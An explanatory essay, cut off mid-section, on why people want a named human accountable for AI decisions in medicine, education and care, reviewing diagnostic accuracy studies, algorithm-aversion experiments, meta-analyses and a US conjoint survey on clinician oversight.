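# Why people insist on human accountability in medicine, education and care work when AI is accurate

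## Accuracy and accountability as separate demands

In medicine, education and care work, AI systems increasingly help decide what illness a patient has, what grade a pupil receives and how many hours of support a disabled or elderly person gets. On some of these tasks, the systems now match or beat the professionals who used to decide alone. Many people still want a named human to answer for the decision. This may be ordinary caution about a new technology, which should fade as the technology improves, or it may be a demand for something that accuracy does not provide.

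Pancreatic cancer has the worst prognosis of the major cancers, mainly because doctors find it late, and its signs on an abdominal CT scan are often faint enough that radiologists disagree about them. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (Alves, Schuurmans et al., 2025) compared an AI system with 68 radiologists from 12 countries on the scans of 391 patients, 144 of whom had the cancer. The study measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The AI scored 0.92, and the radiologists' pooled score was 0.88. The researchers had fixed their analysis plan in advance and kept the test scans out of the AI's training data.

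Suppose this system wrongly rates a woman's scan as clear. The 0.92 gave her a good reason to prefer the software to an average radiologist before the scan, but it doesn't help her after the miss. She will probably want to know why the error happened. She may want whoever put the system in charge to suffer some consequence for it, or at least to face her. And she will want someone to put things right, as far as is still possible, with treatment, money or a changed procedure.

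Those wants correspond to the three parts of accountability. A person or body is accountable for a decision when others can make them explain it, bear consequences for it and put it right. Accuracy is how often a system's outputs agree with some reference, and improving it provides none of these three things. A more accurate system would leave fewer patients in this woman's position, which is a large benefit, but those patients would still have the same questions and would have nobody new to ask.

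The difference between accuracy and accountability is least obvious for explanation, because AI systems can explain their reasoning well. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, had physicians grade how well o1-preview, an OpenAI model, set out its reasoning on 20 teaching cases. The model earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups, while attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) had earned one on 28 of 80. Still, explaining is a separate skill from being right. The pancreatic system had to produce a map of suspicious spots along with each score, but Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026), in *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, found no evaluation of those maps in the published study. Without that evaluation, a radiologist cannot tell whether the system locates tumours or relies on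 indirect signs such as a widened duct. An accountable explanation also has to come from someone whom a patient, a court or a licensing board can question and hold to the answer.

A party can face consequences only if it has something to lose, such as money, a licence or a reputation, and redress has to come from a party with the authority to reopen a case or pay for the harm. Software has nothing of its own to lose, and any authority it has comes from the organisation that runs it.

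The accountable party need not be the doctor. Liability, the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, is one form of accountability, and it can fall on a hospital or a manufacturer. To decide whether a clinician is liable, courts compare what the clinician did with the standard of care, the conduct that malpractice law expects of a reasonably competent clinician. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, and argues that organisations often leave the duties for a clinical AI system unclearly divided among them. The wish for accountability can therefore be met without the wish for a human decision-maker, or the reverse. For example, a hospital could accept full liability for scans that no doctor looked at, or a doctor could look at every scan without being accountable for any of them.

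Members of the public tend to ask for accuracy and human control together. Ipsos reported in *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* that 78 people in three British workshops in spring 2026 put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the medicines and devices regulator, drew on a wider body of evidence in 2026 and linked trust to accountability and to people's ability to understand and challenge a decision. These findings do not prove that the two demands are separate, since someone may want a doctor to check the AI's work only because two readers catch more errors than one.

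### Accurate against what, and for whom

A claim that AI is "more accurate than doctors" depends on which doctors it was compared with, which patients were studied and how the correct diagnosis was established. The pancreatic study had an unusually reliable standard for this, because tissue analysis confirmed every cancer and patients counted as free of it only after tissue analysis or at least three years of follow-up. Few decisions in health, schooling or care can be checked as reliably.

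In the best-known recent comparison in emergency medicine, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the written records of real patients at a Boston hospital, at three points between arrival and admission. Two attending physicians listed likely diagnoses from the same records. Two others graded all the lists without knowing which came from the model, and when asked to guess, they mostly said they could not tell. In the version that *Science* published in April 2026, covering 76 patients, o1 identified the correct diagnosis at triage in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for the two physicians. Wei Xing, a University of Sheffield researcher who cited these figures in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, called the gap genuine. The model dates from December 2024, and newer ones have kept improving, so AI can probably do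 at least this well on the task now.

The task was narrow, though. The model worked from text alone, while a doctor also examines the patient. Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, conceded in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

How accurate AI seems also depends on which clinicians it is compared with. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reported that an AI model beat less experienced clinicians but fell short of expert dermatologists. A patient who would otherwise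 wait months for any specialist and a patient who already has an excellent one should draw different conclusions from the same result.

What an alarm means for the person who receives it also depends on how common the cancer is among the people tested. In the pancreatic reader study, 37% of the patients had cancer. Hunsaker and colleagues point out that the figure is about 1.6% among people under surveillance because the disease runs in their family. They give the system's specificity, the share of cancer-free patients it correctly clears, as 84.6%. If that held outside the study, then among 1,000 such relatives about 16 would have cancer and about 152 of the rest would get a false alarm. Even if the system caught all 16, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. With the same accuracy, about four alarms in five would be real in the study's own mix of patients.

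Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. Xing criticized the emergency study for not analyzing where or for whom the model fails, so nobody knows whether its mistakes cluster among elderly patients or people who speak little English. A patient who asks "but is it right about me?" is therefore asking a sensible statistical question that a higher average would not answer.

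Outside medicine, the standard for judging accuracy is less certain. No test can establish what mark an essay deserves in the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Marking systems are usually compared with the mark that a senior examiner or a panel would give, so an "accurate" system is one that agrees with those examiners, and two good examiners can differ. When an algorithm predicts grades for an exam that nobody sat, there are no results to check them against. In care assessment, the standard may be a professional's view of how much help someone needs, or the amount that similar people received in the past. If those past amounts were too low, the second standard would treat equally low amounts as correct. People assessed in these settings may reasonably dispute the standard as well as the result, and will need somebody to dispute it with.

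### Reasons for wanting a human

At least five different reasons could lie behind the demand:

- doubt that the AI performs as well as its promoters claim
- the wish to be treated as an individual and not as a member of a statistical group
- the belief that machines lack moral understanding, whatever their technical skill
- the need for someone to blame when things go wrong
- the value of a human relationship in its own right, as part of good care or good teaching

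*Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (2026), a review of 25 interview and focus-group studies with 528 participants, found worries about reliability in 11 studies, about the doctor-patient relationship in 11, and about trust and accountability in 13. One participant said, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool." Eighteen Norwegian patients interviewed about prostate cancer diagnosis were more forgiving of human errors than of AI errors. But some British Bangladeshi patients valued an AI symptom checker for sensitive problems because no human would be listening. Interviews like these can identify patients' reasons, but the counts are weak evidence of how common or strong each reason is.

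The reasons are also harder to sort than the list suggests. Performance-based objections to AI should fade once evidence shows that it does the task well, while principle-based objections remain however well it does. Doubt about reliability is performance-based, and valuing a relationship is mostly principle-based. The wish to be treated as an individual could be either. Heart patients who discussed a survival-prediction algorithm said that everybody has their own risk factors, which is a testable claim about accuracy. Another patient with the same complaint may simply want to be heard. One of the Norwegian participants asked, "If it learns wrong, who corrects it?", expressing both a doubt about performance and a demand for redress.

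### Transitional or stable

Under the transitional hypothesis, the demand for a human is mostly performance-based, so it should shrink as people see proof that the AI does the task at least as well as a professional, as they become familiar with such systems, and as time passes. Under the stable hypothesis, the demand is mostly principle-based and should persist despite all three changes.

Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" to mean preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs as well or better, and "algorithm appreciation" to mean preferring an algorithm's judgment to a human's. Neither term identifies a cause. People may be averse because they hold a false belief about error rates or because only humans can be held to account, and simply asking which they would choose doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

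Each prediction has a weakness as a test. An experimenter can tell participants that the AI is more accurate, but those who don't believe it will appear to object on principle. People who already use AI may have liked it from the start, which would make familiarity seem more persuasive than it is. Surveys taken years apart can't separate growing trust from improvements in the systems or the effects of recent scandals. Both explanations may also be partly right. Demand for human accountability could fall as evidence of the AI's accuracy accumulates and then level off, and the remaining demand would be the best estimate of the principled objection.

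Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make a strong case for the stable view in a medical commentary, summarised by UVA Research News in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They argue that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, however accurate AI diagnosis becomes. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should run. Good doctors often depart from the textbook answer, and someone must be accountable when they do. Rodman also helped to show o1 beating physicians, so doubt about AI's diagnostic ability can hardly explain his position.

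Parsons and Rodman hold that decisions about managing a patient's care have no single correct answer, but Brodeur and colleagues scored such decisions on five written cases, using a marking scheme built with 25 experts. The o1-preview model's median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. This result narrows the range of decisions in which judgment is a human speciality, but it does not refute Parsons and Rodman, because a fixed marking scheme cannot account for which risks a particular patient would rather take. Parsons and Rodman also contend that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". This is a claim about the quality of decisions, so it fails if such systems decide better. The case for accountability would then have to rest on what patients are owed afterwards.

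Both men are doctors, and their profession has an interest in the question. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reported that American patients were more comfortable with such decisions than their physicians were, provided that human oversight stayed in place.

Regulators have begun to take up the transitional idea. The UK commission has recommended staged authorisations for new medical AI models. The government announcement *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares these to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The comparison fits supervision better than accountability, because a driver who passes the test no longer needs supervision but still has to answer for a crash.

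The cases that follow, from mock jurors to England's 2020 exam grades and the checking of breast scans, differ in how well they test these predictions. Some vary only the AI's accuracy, while others show what people did when a real system made a decision about them.

### Review that changes outcomes and review that does not

A common way to meet the demand for human accountability is to put a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. The reviewer can override the AI's recommendation. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when their own evidence contradicts it.

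Earlier experiments that Brodeur and colleagues used for comparison suggest that reviewers can rely on AI too much or too little. On the five management cases, physicians with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had a median score of 41%. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, and physicians without it 34%. Xing suggested that the doctors may have been deferring to the model, although similar scores do not prove that they gave similar answers. On six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but physicians with access to it scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by physicians without it.

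In meaningful oversight, human reviewers have the information, time and authority to change outcomes, and sometimes change them correctly. Ceremonial oversight exists formally but almost never changes an outcome. Counting overrides becomes a less reliable way to distinguish the two as AI improves. If a system errs in one case in a hundred, a flawless reviewer overrides it about once in a hundred cases, while a reviewer who signs without reading never does. Over 50 cases, there is about a 60% chance that the system makes no errors and the two reviewers' records are identical. A hospital or exam board could tell them apart sooner by slipping known errors into the queue and checking who catches them.

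## Experiments on choosing between human and algorithmic judgment

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that simple statistical formulas did better than the experts who normally made these judgments. Clinical psychologists reacted with disbelief. For decades afterwards researchers treated distrust of algorithms as an established fact, although few had tested when it appears or what causes it. The experiments that began to test these questions bear on the transitional hypothesis, because several of them gave people good reason to think an algorithm was better and then recorded what they chose.

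### Losing faith in an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first, participants played business school admissions officers and used the files of real past students to forecast how each had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. One of four groups first saw the model's forecasts for 15 students next to the true results, another made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus of up to $10.

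The model outperformed human forecasters in every study. The humans made 15–29% more error than the model on the admissions task and 90–97% more on a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the model and a human perform, and the model did better for 83% of them, but as a group they were among the least likely to choose it. When the researchers counted only those who had seen the model do better, this reluctance remained clear in three of the four studies that could test it, but could have been due to chance in the fourth.

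Participants seem to have learned more from the model's mistakes than from the human's. In the first study, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with about 2.6 among people who had. Seeing the human's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of four studies. Most people who were equally confident in both still bet on the human.

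This is a problem for the transitional hypothesis, which predicts that evidence of good performance will persuade people to accept algorithms. A track record long enough to prove that an algorithm is better will almost always contain errors, and those errors may reduce people's trust more than the algorithm's average performance increases it. However, part of the effect may be due to disappointed expectations. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it did so for only 6.

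*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants were told in advance that a model for predicting pupils' maths scores was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Of those who had to use its forecasts unchanged or rely entirely on their own, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a later study with 816 participants, 71% of those who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 points chose the model, as did 71% of those limited to five points and 68% of those limited to two, compared with 47% of those who could not adjust them.

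Two points is a trivial correction to a model that misses by 17.5, and people with that allowance used only 1.3 points of it on average, so they can hardly have valued it as a way to fix bad forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with forecasts of bicycle rentals and got a similar result, with 51% of participants choosing the model when it was fixed and 74% when it was adjustable. Half of the 280 participants also saw charts of how the model reached its predictions. This made no detectable difference, as 64% of those who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants saw the charts only once, so this is weak evidence against the value of explanations in general.

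If being able to adjust a forecast by two points is enough to make people accept an algorithm, a human reviewer who almost never changes the algorithm's output might reassure them nearly as well as one who does. The comparison is imperfect, because participants in these experiments made the adjustments themselves, and their own chance of a bonus depended on the result. A patient can't adjust the reading of a scan and has to rely on a radiologist to do it.

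### Preferring the algorithm's advice

Four years after the first aversion paper, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looked like the opposite. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a second estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved by dividing the change in the estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. A score of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

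In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off his actual weight. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm and 30% when it was attributed to people. Participants also relied more on the algorithm when predicting song rankings (37% against 21%) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). When 119 researchers in the field tried to predict the attraction result, on average they expected people to prefer the human advice.

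The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, people who had not yet seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. Their own participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People appear fairly willing to use an algorithm until they see it fail. This is a narrower claim than the one later authors have often cited the 2015 paper to support, that people generally dislike algorithms.

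Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgment is the alternative. When participants chose whose estimate would set their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore ordinary overconfidence. The problem was worse among experienced forecasters. Seventy American national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their jobs gave little weight to advice from any source, and with an algorithm's advice available, they were less accurate than members of the public. If doctors and teachers behave the same way, part of their insistence on human judgment may be attachment to their own, which is a poor guide to what patients and pupils want.

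### Patients who think their case is different

Participants had little at stake in these forecasts beyond a small bonus. In 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge studied the same question in medicine, with experiments on prevention, diagnosis and treatment. As they summarised the results in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), people were less likely to use a service if an AI provided it than if a comparable human did. They would also pay more to switch from the AI to the human than from the human to the AI.

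Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed that people resist medical AI because of "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will treat a patient as an average case and overlook what is unusual about her body or circumstances. Dietvorst and colleagues had found a hint of this in 2015. Their participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each business student individually, but did not think humans had this advantage when ranking states.

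Longoni and colleagues tested this explanation by trying to remove people's worry that an AI would miss what is unusual about them. The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was personalized to the patient, and also when participants were considering care for someone else. Both results suggest that this worry, called uniqueness neglect, is largely an objection to the AI's expected performance. A convincing promise of personalization answers patients who expect the AI to make an error in their own case. People who believed on principle that only humans should make medical decisions would presumably want the same rule for other patients.

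Resistance also vanished when a human doctor oversaw the AI's decisions. In NYU Stern's summary of the research, Bonezzi recommends enlisting physicians "to verify and endorse" what the AI advises. Verifying the advice may catch errors, while endorsing it gives the patient a person who stands behind it. The experiment offered both at once, so it can't show which one patients were responding to.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) argued in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider, provided the AI is better* that the original paper had overstated people's resistance to medical AI. They re-examined three experiments in which people compared two providers. People preferred the human when a human and an AI were equally accurate, but they preferred the AI in all six comparisons where it was more accurate. In those six, preference was rated on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference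 and higher scores favoured the AI. When the AI was somewhat more accurate, the average scores were 4.64 for skin cancer screening, 4.75 for emergency triage and 5.25 for pacemaker surgery. When it was much more accurate, they were 5.97, 5.54 and 5.48.

Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that people's preference for a superior AI was weaker than their preference for an equally superior human. Being human was one advantage among several, and enough accuracy could outweigh it. In another of their experiments, people chose among providers that differed in type, price and accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%), and the researchers estimated how much each feature influenced their choices. Type of provider mattered most, with accuracy a close second and price far behind.

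Nearly everyone in that experiment wanted more accuracy, but individuals differed widely in how much weight they put on having a human, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 52. If those weights followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of the participants would have preferred the automated provider at the same price and accuracy. Pezzo and Beckstead worried in a rejoinder that later authors would cite the work as proof that patients reject AI however good it is. The data better support the weaker claim that many patients, though not all, want the AI to be better by some margin before they give up the human.

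Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), found that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand, and partly because they wrongly believe they understand how human doctors decide. A patient who prefers a doctor for the second reason may be mistaken, but she can still ask the doctor to explain a decision, which is a separate advantage.

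### Decisions with moral content

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray provided the clearest early evidence that good performance might not overcome people's objections to machine decisions. In their 2018 paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, they found this aversion in driving, legal, medical and military decisions. They traced it to the belief that machines lack a complete mind because they can neither fully think nor feel. Participants remained averse even when the machine's decision turned out well, which would not be expected if they objected only to poor performance.

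The result does not prove that the aversion would persist despite overwhelming evidence of good moral judgment, because a good outcome in one case does not establish a better record over many. It is also unclear what would count as such evidence, since people who disagree about the right answer will disagree about whether the machine found it.

### Pooling the results

By 2025 several teams had combined the experiments in meta-analyses, which convert the results of many studies to a common scale and average them. The usual scale is Cohen's d. To calculate it, researchers subtract the average response to the human from the average response to the AI, then divide the result by the standard deviation of the responses. A negative d means that people responded less favourably to the AI.

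Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 such effects from 76,142 participants over two decades and found an average d of −0.21. On a seven-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that would be a gap of about a third of a point. If both groups' responses follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen person judging the AI would be less favourable than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

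The average aversion to AI is small, but it could come from nearly everyone being slightly less keen on AI, or from a minority who refuse it outright while the rest don't mind. A health service would have to treat these two situations very differently, and the effect size d does not distinguish between them. The average also combines very different tasks. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effects from more than 119,000 people and found an average effect of −0.15, with individual effects ranging from −2.04 to 1.53.

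Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tried to explain why the results vary so much. Their analysis covered 163 studies, more than 82,000 reactions and 93 "decision contexts", such as cancer diagnosis or the screening of job applicants (MIT, *How we really judge AI*, 2025). Under their capability–personalization framework, people favour AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. To test this, coders rated every context on both conditions (MIT Sloan, *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*).

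The table gives the averages after Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers. The last column gives the range that should contain the true effects of about four in five similar studies.

| How coders rated the task | Average d | Expected range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI more capable, personalization unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personalization necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
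| AI less capable, personalization necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, personalization unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The second row matters most here because much of medicine, teaching and care probably belongs there or soon will. When a task called for personalization, people were about as averse to AI that seemed more capable as to AI that seemed less capable. This favours the stable hypothesis. It also appears to contradict Pezzo and Beckstead's reanalysis, in which patients chose the more accurate AI for skin cancer screening, a task MIT Sloan lists among those where people are reluctant to rely on AI.

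The conflict comes mostly from differences in method. Qin and colleagues compared different tasks, using coders' general impressions of what AI can do. Longoni and colleagues varied the accuracy figures within a single task and presented the two providers side by side. Many of the medical experiments also held accuracy equal, so people had no performance advantage to respond to. The framework is therefore better at predicting where people will hesitate than what they will do when they have clear evidence that the AI is better. The evidence for the second row is also limited, with 27 effects from 14 samples. With the dividing lines moved to the median ratings, the average in that row was still −0.36, but the expected range extended to just above zero.

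Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how emotional and how analytical each task was, and these ratings did not predict where people would favour AI. Personalization, the feeling that somebody has considered one's particular case, may matter more than whether the subject is emotional.

### Whether the aversion is fading

Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to AI have become less negative over time, approaching neutral in the most recent years. They also found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so artificial experiments may have produced part of the aversion seen in older work. Li and colleagues also found an upward trend, about 0.02 per year on the d scale. At that rate, an average gap of −0.15 would close in seven or eight years.

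Zehnle and colleagues saw the fall particularly in cognitive responses, meaning judgments of how competent the AI is or how well it performs. This is what the transitional hypothesis predicts for performance-based objections. But people's comfort with AI may not have improved as much, and they may not act on their better opinion of it. After accounting for other differences between studies, Li and colleagues found lower acceptance when studies measured what people chose or did than when they measured attitudes.

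Li and colleagues also estimate that acceptance is about 0.20 lower for tasks that involve moral judgment, which is equivalent to ten years of the general trend. The gap is similar, 0.23, for tasks that use sensitive personal information. A medical decision can easily involve both. The study's main model fits a single trend to all tasks, so it estimates the average gap for moral tasks over the years and cannot show whether that gap is shrinking.

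The overall trend is a poor guide to medicine because the mix of experiments changes from year to year. If researchers now run more studies of business software and fewer of surgery, the average response to AI will improve even if nobody has changed their mind about surgery. Zehnle and colleagues found large differences between fields, with harsher responses in transport and public safety than in business and management. Resistance to medical AI has probably softened too, since opinions of AI's competence have generally risen and accuracy clearly influenced the patients in Longoni's experiments. Confirming this would require giving comparable people the same medical choice several years apart.

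Limited realism is a problem for all of these estimates. Only 7 of the 287 effects that Li and colleagues collected came from real settings, and these did not differ detectably from the rest. Seven effects are too few to contradict the finding by Zehnle and colleagues that aversion shrinks in realistic studies, or to predict how a hospital's patients will behave.

### Preference when nobody has to answer

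Almost all of these experiments measured preference, trust or use, with little attention to accountability. In the forecasting studies, the human alternative to the model was usually the participant, and otherwise an anonymous stranger who would never have to explain a bad guess or make up for a lost bonus. People still turned against the model after seeing it err. Aversion to algorithms can evidently arise when no accountable person is available, so finding it among patients is not evidence that they want someone accountable. Likewise, a person's willingness to take an algorithm's advice about song rankings doesn't show who they think should answer for a refused operation.

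The medical experiments have a different problem. Participants will have assumed, without being told, that a human doctor is licensed, employed, insured and identifiable. Changing "doctor" to "computer" therefore changes both who does the reasoning and who can be held to account. The extra value people place on a human provider could come from either difference.

Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.34 lower for AI that carries out decisions than for AI that only advises, one of the largest differences in their results. How much users took part in the process made no detectable difference. We would expect people who want an answerable human to object more to AI that acts alone, but we would expect the same of people who fear losing control or being replaced, and the data do not separate these motives.

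Most participants also chose before anything had gone wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues did study what people do after an error, but their participants could only stop using the model, not demand a reason or a remedy. The participants were also not the subjects of the forecasts. MIT Sloan notes that a recruiter may regard ranking CVs as an impersonal task that suits AI, while the applicants consider the same decision very personal.

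A better test would vary the provider and the accountable party independently. With accuracy held equal, participants might choose between an AI whose hospital accepts full responsibility for its errors and a doctor whose errors nobody will explain or compensate. If accountability drives their preference, many should choose the AI. An American choice experiment partly resembles this test because it varied AI accuracy and clinician oversight separately.

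## A survey experiment on AI accuracy and clinician oversight

In December 2024, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, mostly from the University of Michigan and Michigan State University, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that they had a worrying rash, which might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a nearby medical facility would photograph the rash, and an AI model would give an initial diagnosis. The researchers described pairs of such visits and asked each person which they would prefer. They varied the AI's performance and the presence of a clinician separately, so the results, published in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), show roughly how much AI performance people would give up to have a clinician present, and the reverse.

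The visits differed in six features. The AI could be worse than a general practitioner, about as good as one, about as good as a specialist, or better than a specialist. A clinician was either present or absent. The AI either had or lacked an endorsement from each of three institutions: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States; the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious hospital group; and the local hospital. Participants read either that the AI's training data represented the US population or that the data were disproportionately white, male and wealthy, or they read nothing about the data. Each person judged 12 visits in six pairs, which gave 36,000 observations.

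Researchers call this design a conjoint experiment. In real life, a clinic with excellent AI may also have more doctors and better equipment, so it would be hard to tell which of these made it popular with patients. Bracic and colleagues avoided this problem by setting every feature of every visit at random. Visits with a clinician therefore had, on average, the same mix of AI performance, endorsements and training data as visits without one. If people chose them more often, the difference must be due to the clinician or to chance. The researchers measured each feature's effect as the average change in the probability that someone chose a visit when only that feature changed, across all combinations of the other features.

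The AI made the initial diagnosis in every visit, so the design also avoids the main problem with the earlier experiments that replaced a doctor with a computer.

### How much accuracy and a clinician each counted

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
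| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 |
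| Local hospital certification | No local hospital certification | +7.8 |

The paper and the University of Michigan's press release, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, give these effects as percentages, but they are percentage points. People had to pick one visit from each pair, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. About half of the visits included a clinician, so the 18-point gap means that a visit had about a 59% chance with a clinician and 41% without one, a relative increase of about 45%. By the same arithmetic, the chance roughly doubled from 31% when the AI was worse than a general practitioner to 63% when it was better than a specialist.

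Bracic and colleagues' conclusion that AI performance mattered most depends on including AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly install. Improving AI from a general practitioner's level to better than specialists adds 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points a clinician adds. An earlier Danish survey of the same type, *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), set its lowest level of AI performance at that of a trained professional, on the assumption that health services would not introduce anything worse. With the same minimum, the clinician would have ranked first in the American survey.

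Suppose people choose between two otherwise identical visits. The first has AI that is better than a specialist but no clinician. The second has a clinician and AI that is as good as a general practitioner. The better AI adds 13.4 points to the first visit, and the clinician adds 18.4 to the second, which puts the second 5 points ahead. If the effects are additive, about 55 in 100 people would choose the visit with the clinician.

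Small changes reverse this result. If the AI in the second visit were worse than a general practitioner, about 64 people in 100 would prefer the first visit. If instead the FDA had approved only the AI in the first visit, about 56 in 100 would prefer that visit. For many people, an institution's approval can make up for the absence of a clinician. All these figures assume that each feature has the same effect regardless of the others, which Bracic and colleagues did not establish.

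In pairs where only one visit had a clinician, participants chose that visit about 68% of the time. They chose the other visit about 32% of the time, presumably because it had better AI or more endorsements. The press release's title is therefore too strong, because it suggests that people accept AI only if a doctor is nearby. The average doesn't show whether some participants insisted on a clinician every time, but clearly not everyone did.

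### Why people wanted the clinician

Participants read whether a clinician would be present during the visit, but not what the clinician would do. They could have imagined the clinician checking the AI's diagnosis, examining the rash, answering questions or taking responsibility for mistakes. When the researchers asked people to explain their first choice in a sentence, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance and 22.7% mentioned the clinician, but these counts don't show what people expected the clinician to do.

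The descriptions also left out who would be liable for a wrong diagnosis. Every visit took place at a medical facility where a professional directed the patient to the booth, so participants could assume that an organisation was responsible for the diagnosis even when no clinician was present. The 18.4 points therefore measure the value of having a clinician in the room, and some participants may have thought they could complain to somebody either way.

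Further analysis of the same data could narrow down the explanations. If people want a clinician mainly to catch errors, her presence should matter less as the AI improves, since a general practitioner can seldom correct an AI that outperforms specialists. It should matter about equally at every level of performance if they want someone to answer for errors. Bracic and colleagues report only the average effect, but each combination of AI performance and clinician presence appeared in roughly 4,500 visits, probably enough to detect a large difference between performance levels. Even a steady effect could reflect a wish for human company or reassurance, so a firmer answer would require an experiment that also varied who was liable.

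The endorsements are similarly ambiguous. FDA approval may have reassured people that the AI worked, or that a public body would have to answer if it didn't. Participants valued the local hospital's certification least, although Bracic and colleagues point out that local checks are the ones that show whether an AI works well in a particular hospital.

People may not get what they wanted from the clinician, whatever that was. Nicholson Price, a law professor and one of the researchers, warned in the press release that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will have the training, time or skill to oversee AI during individual visits. The presence of a clinician who couldn't judge the AI's output would still have made the visit more attractive to these participants.

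### Judging medical answers by reading them

Bracic and colleagues told participants how good the AI was, but patients seldom get this information. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how people judge medical answers from the text alone. They took patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. In each of three experiments, about 100 people read ten answers drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

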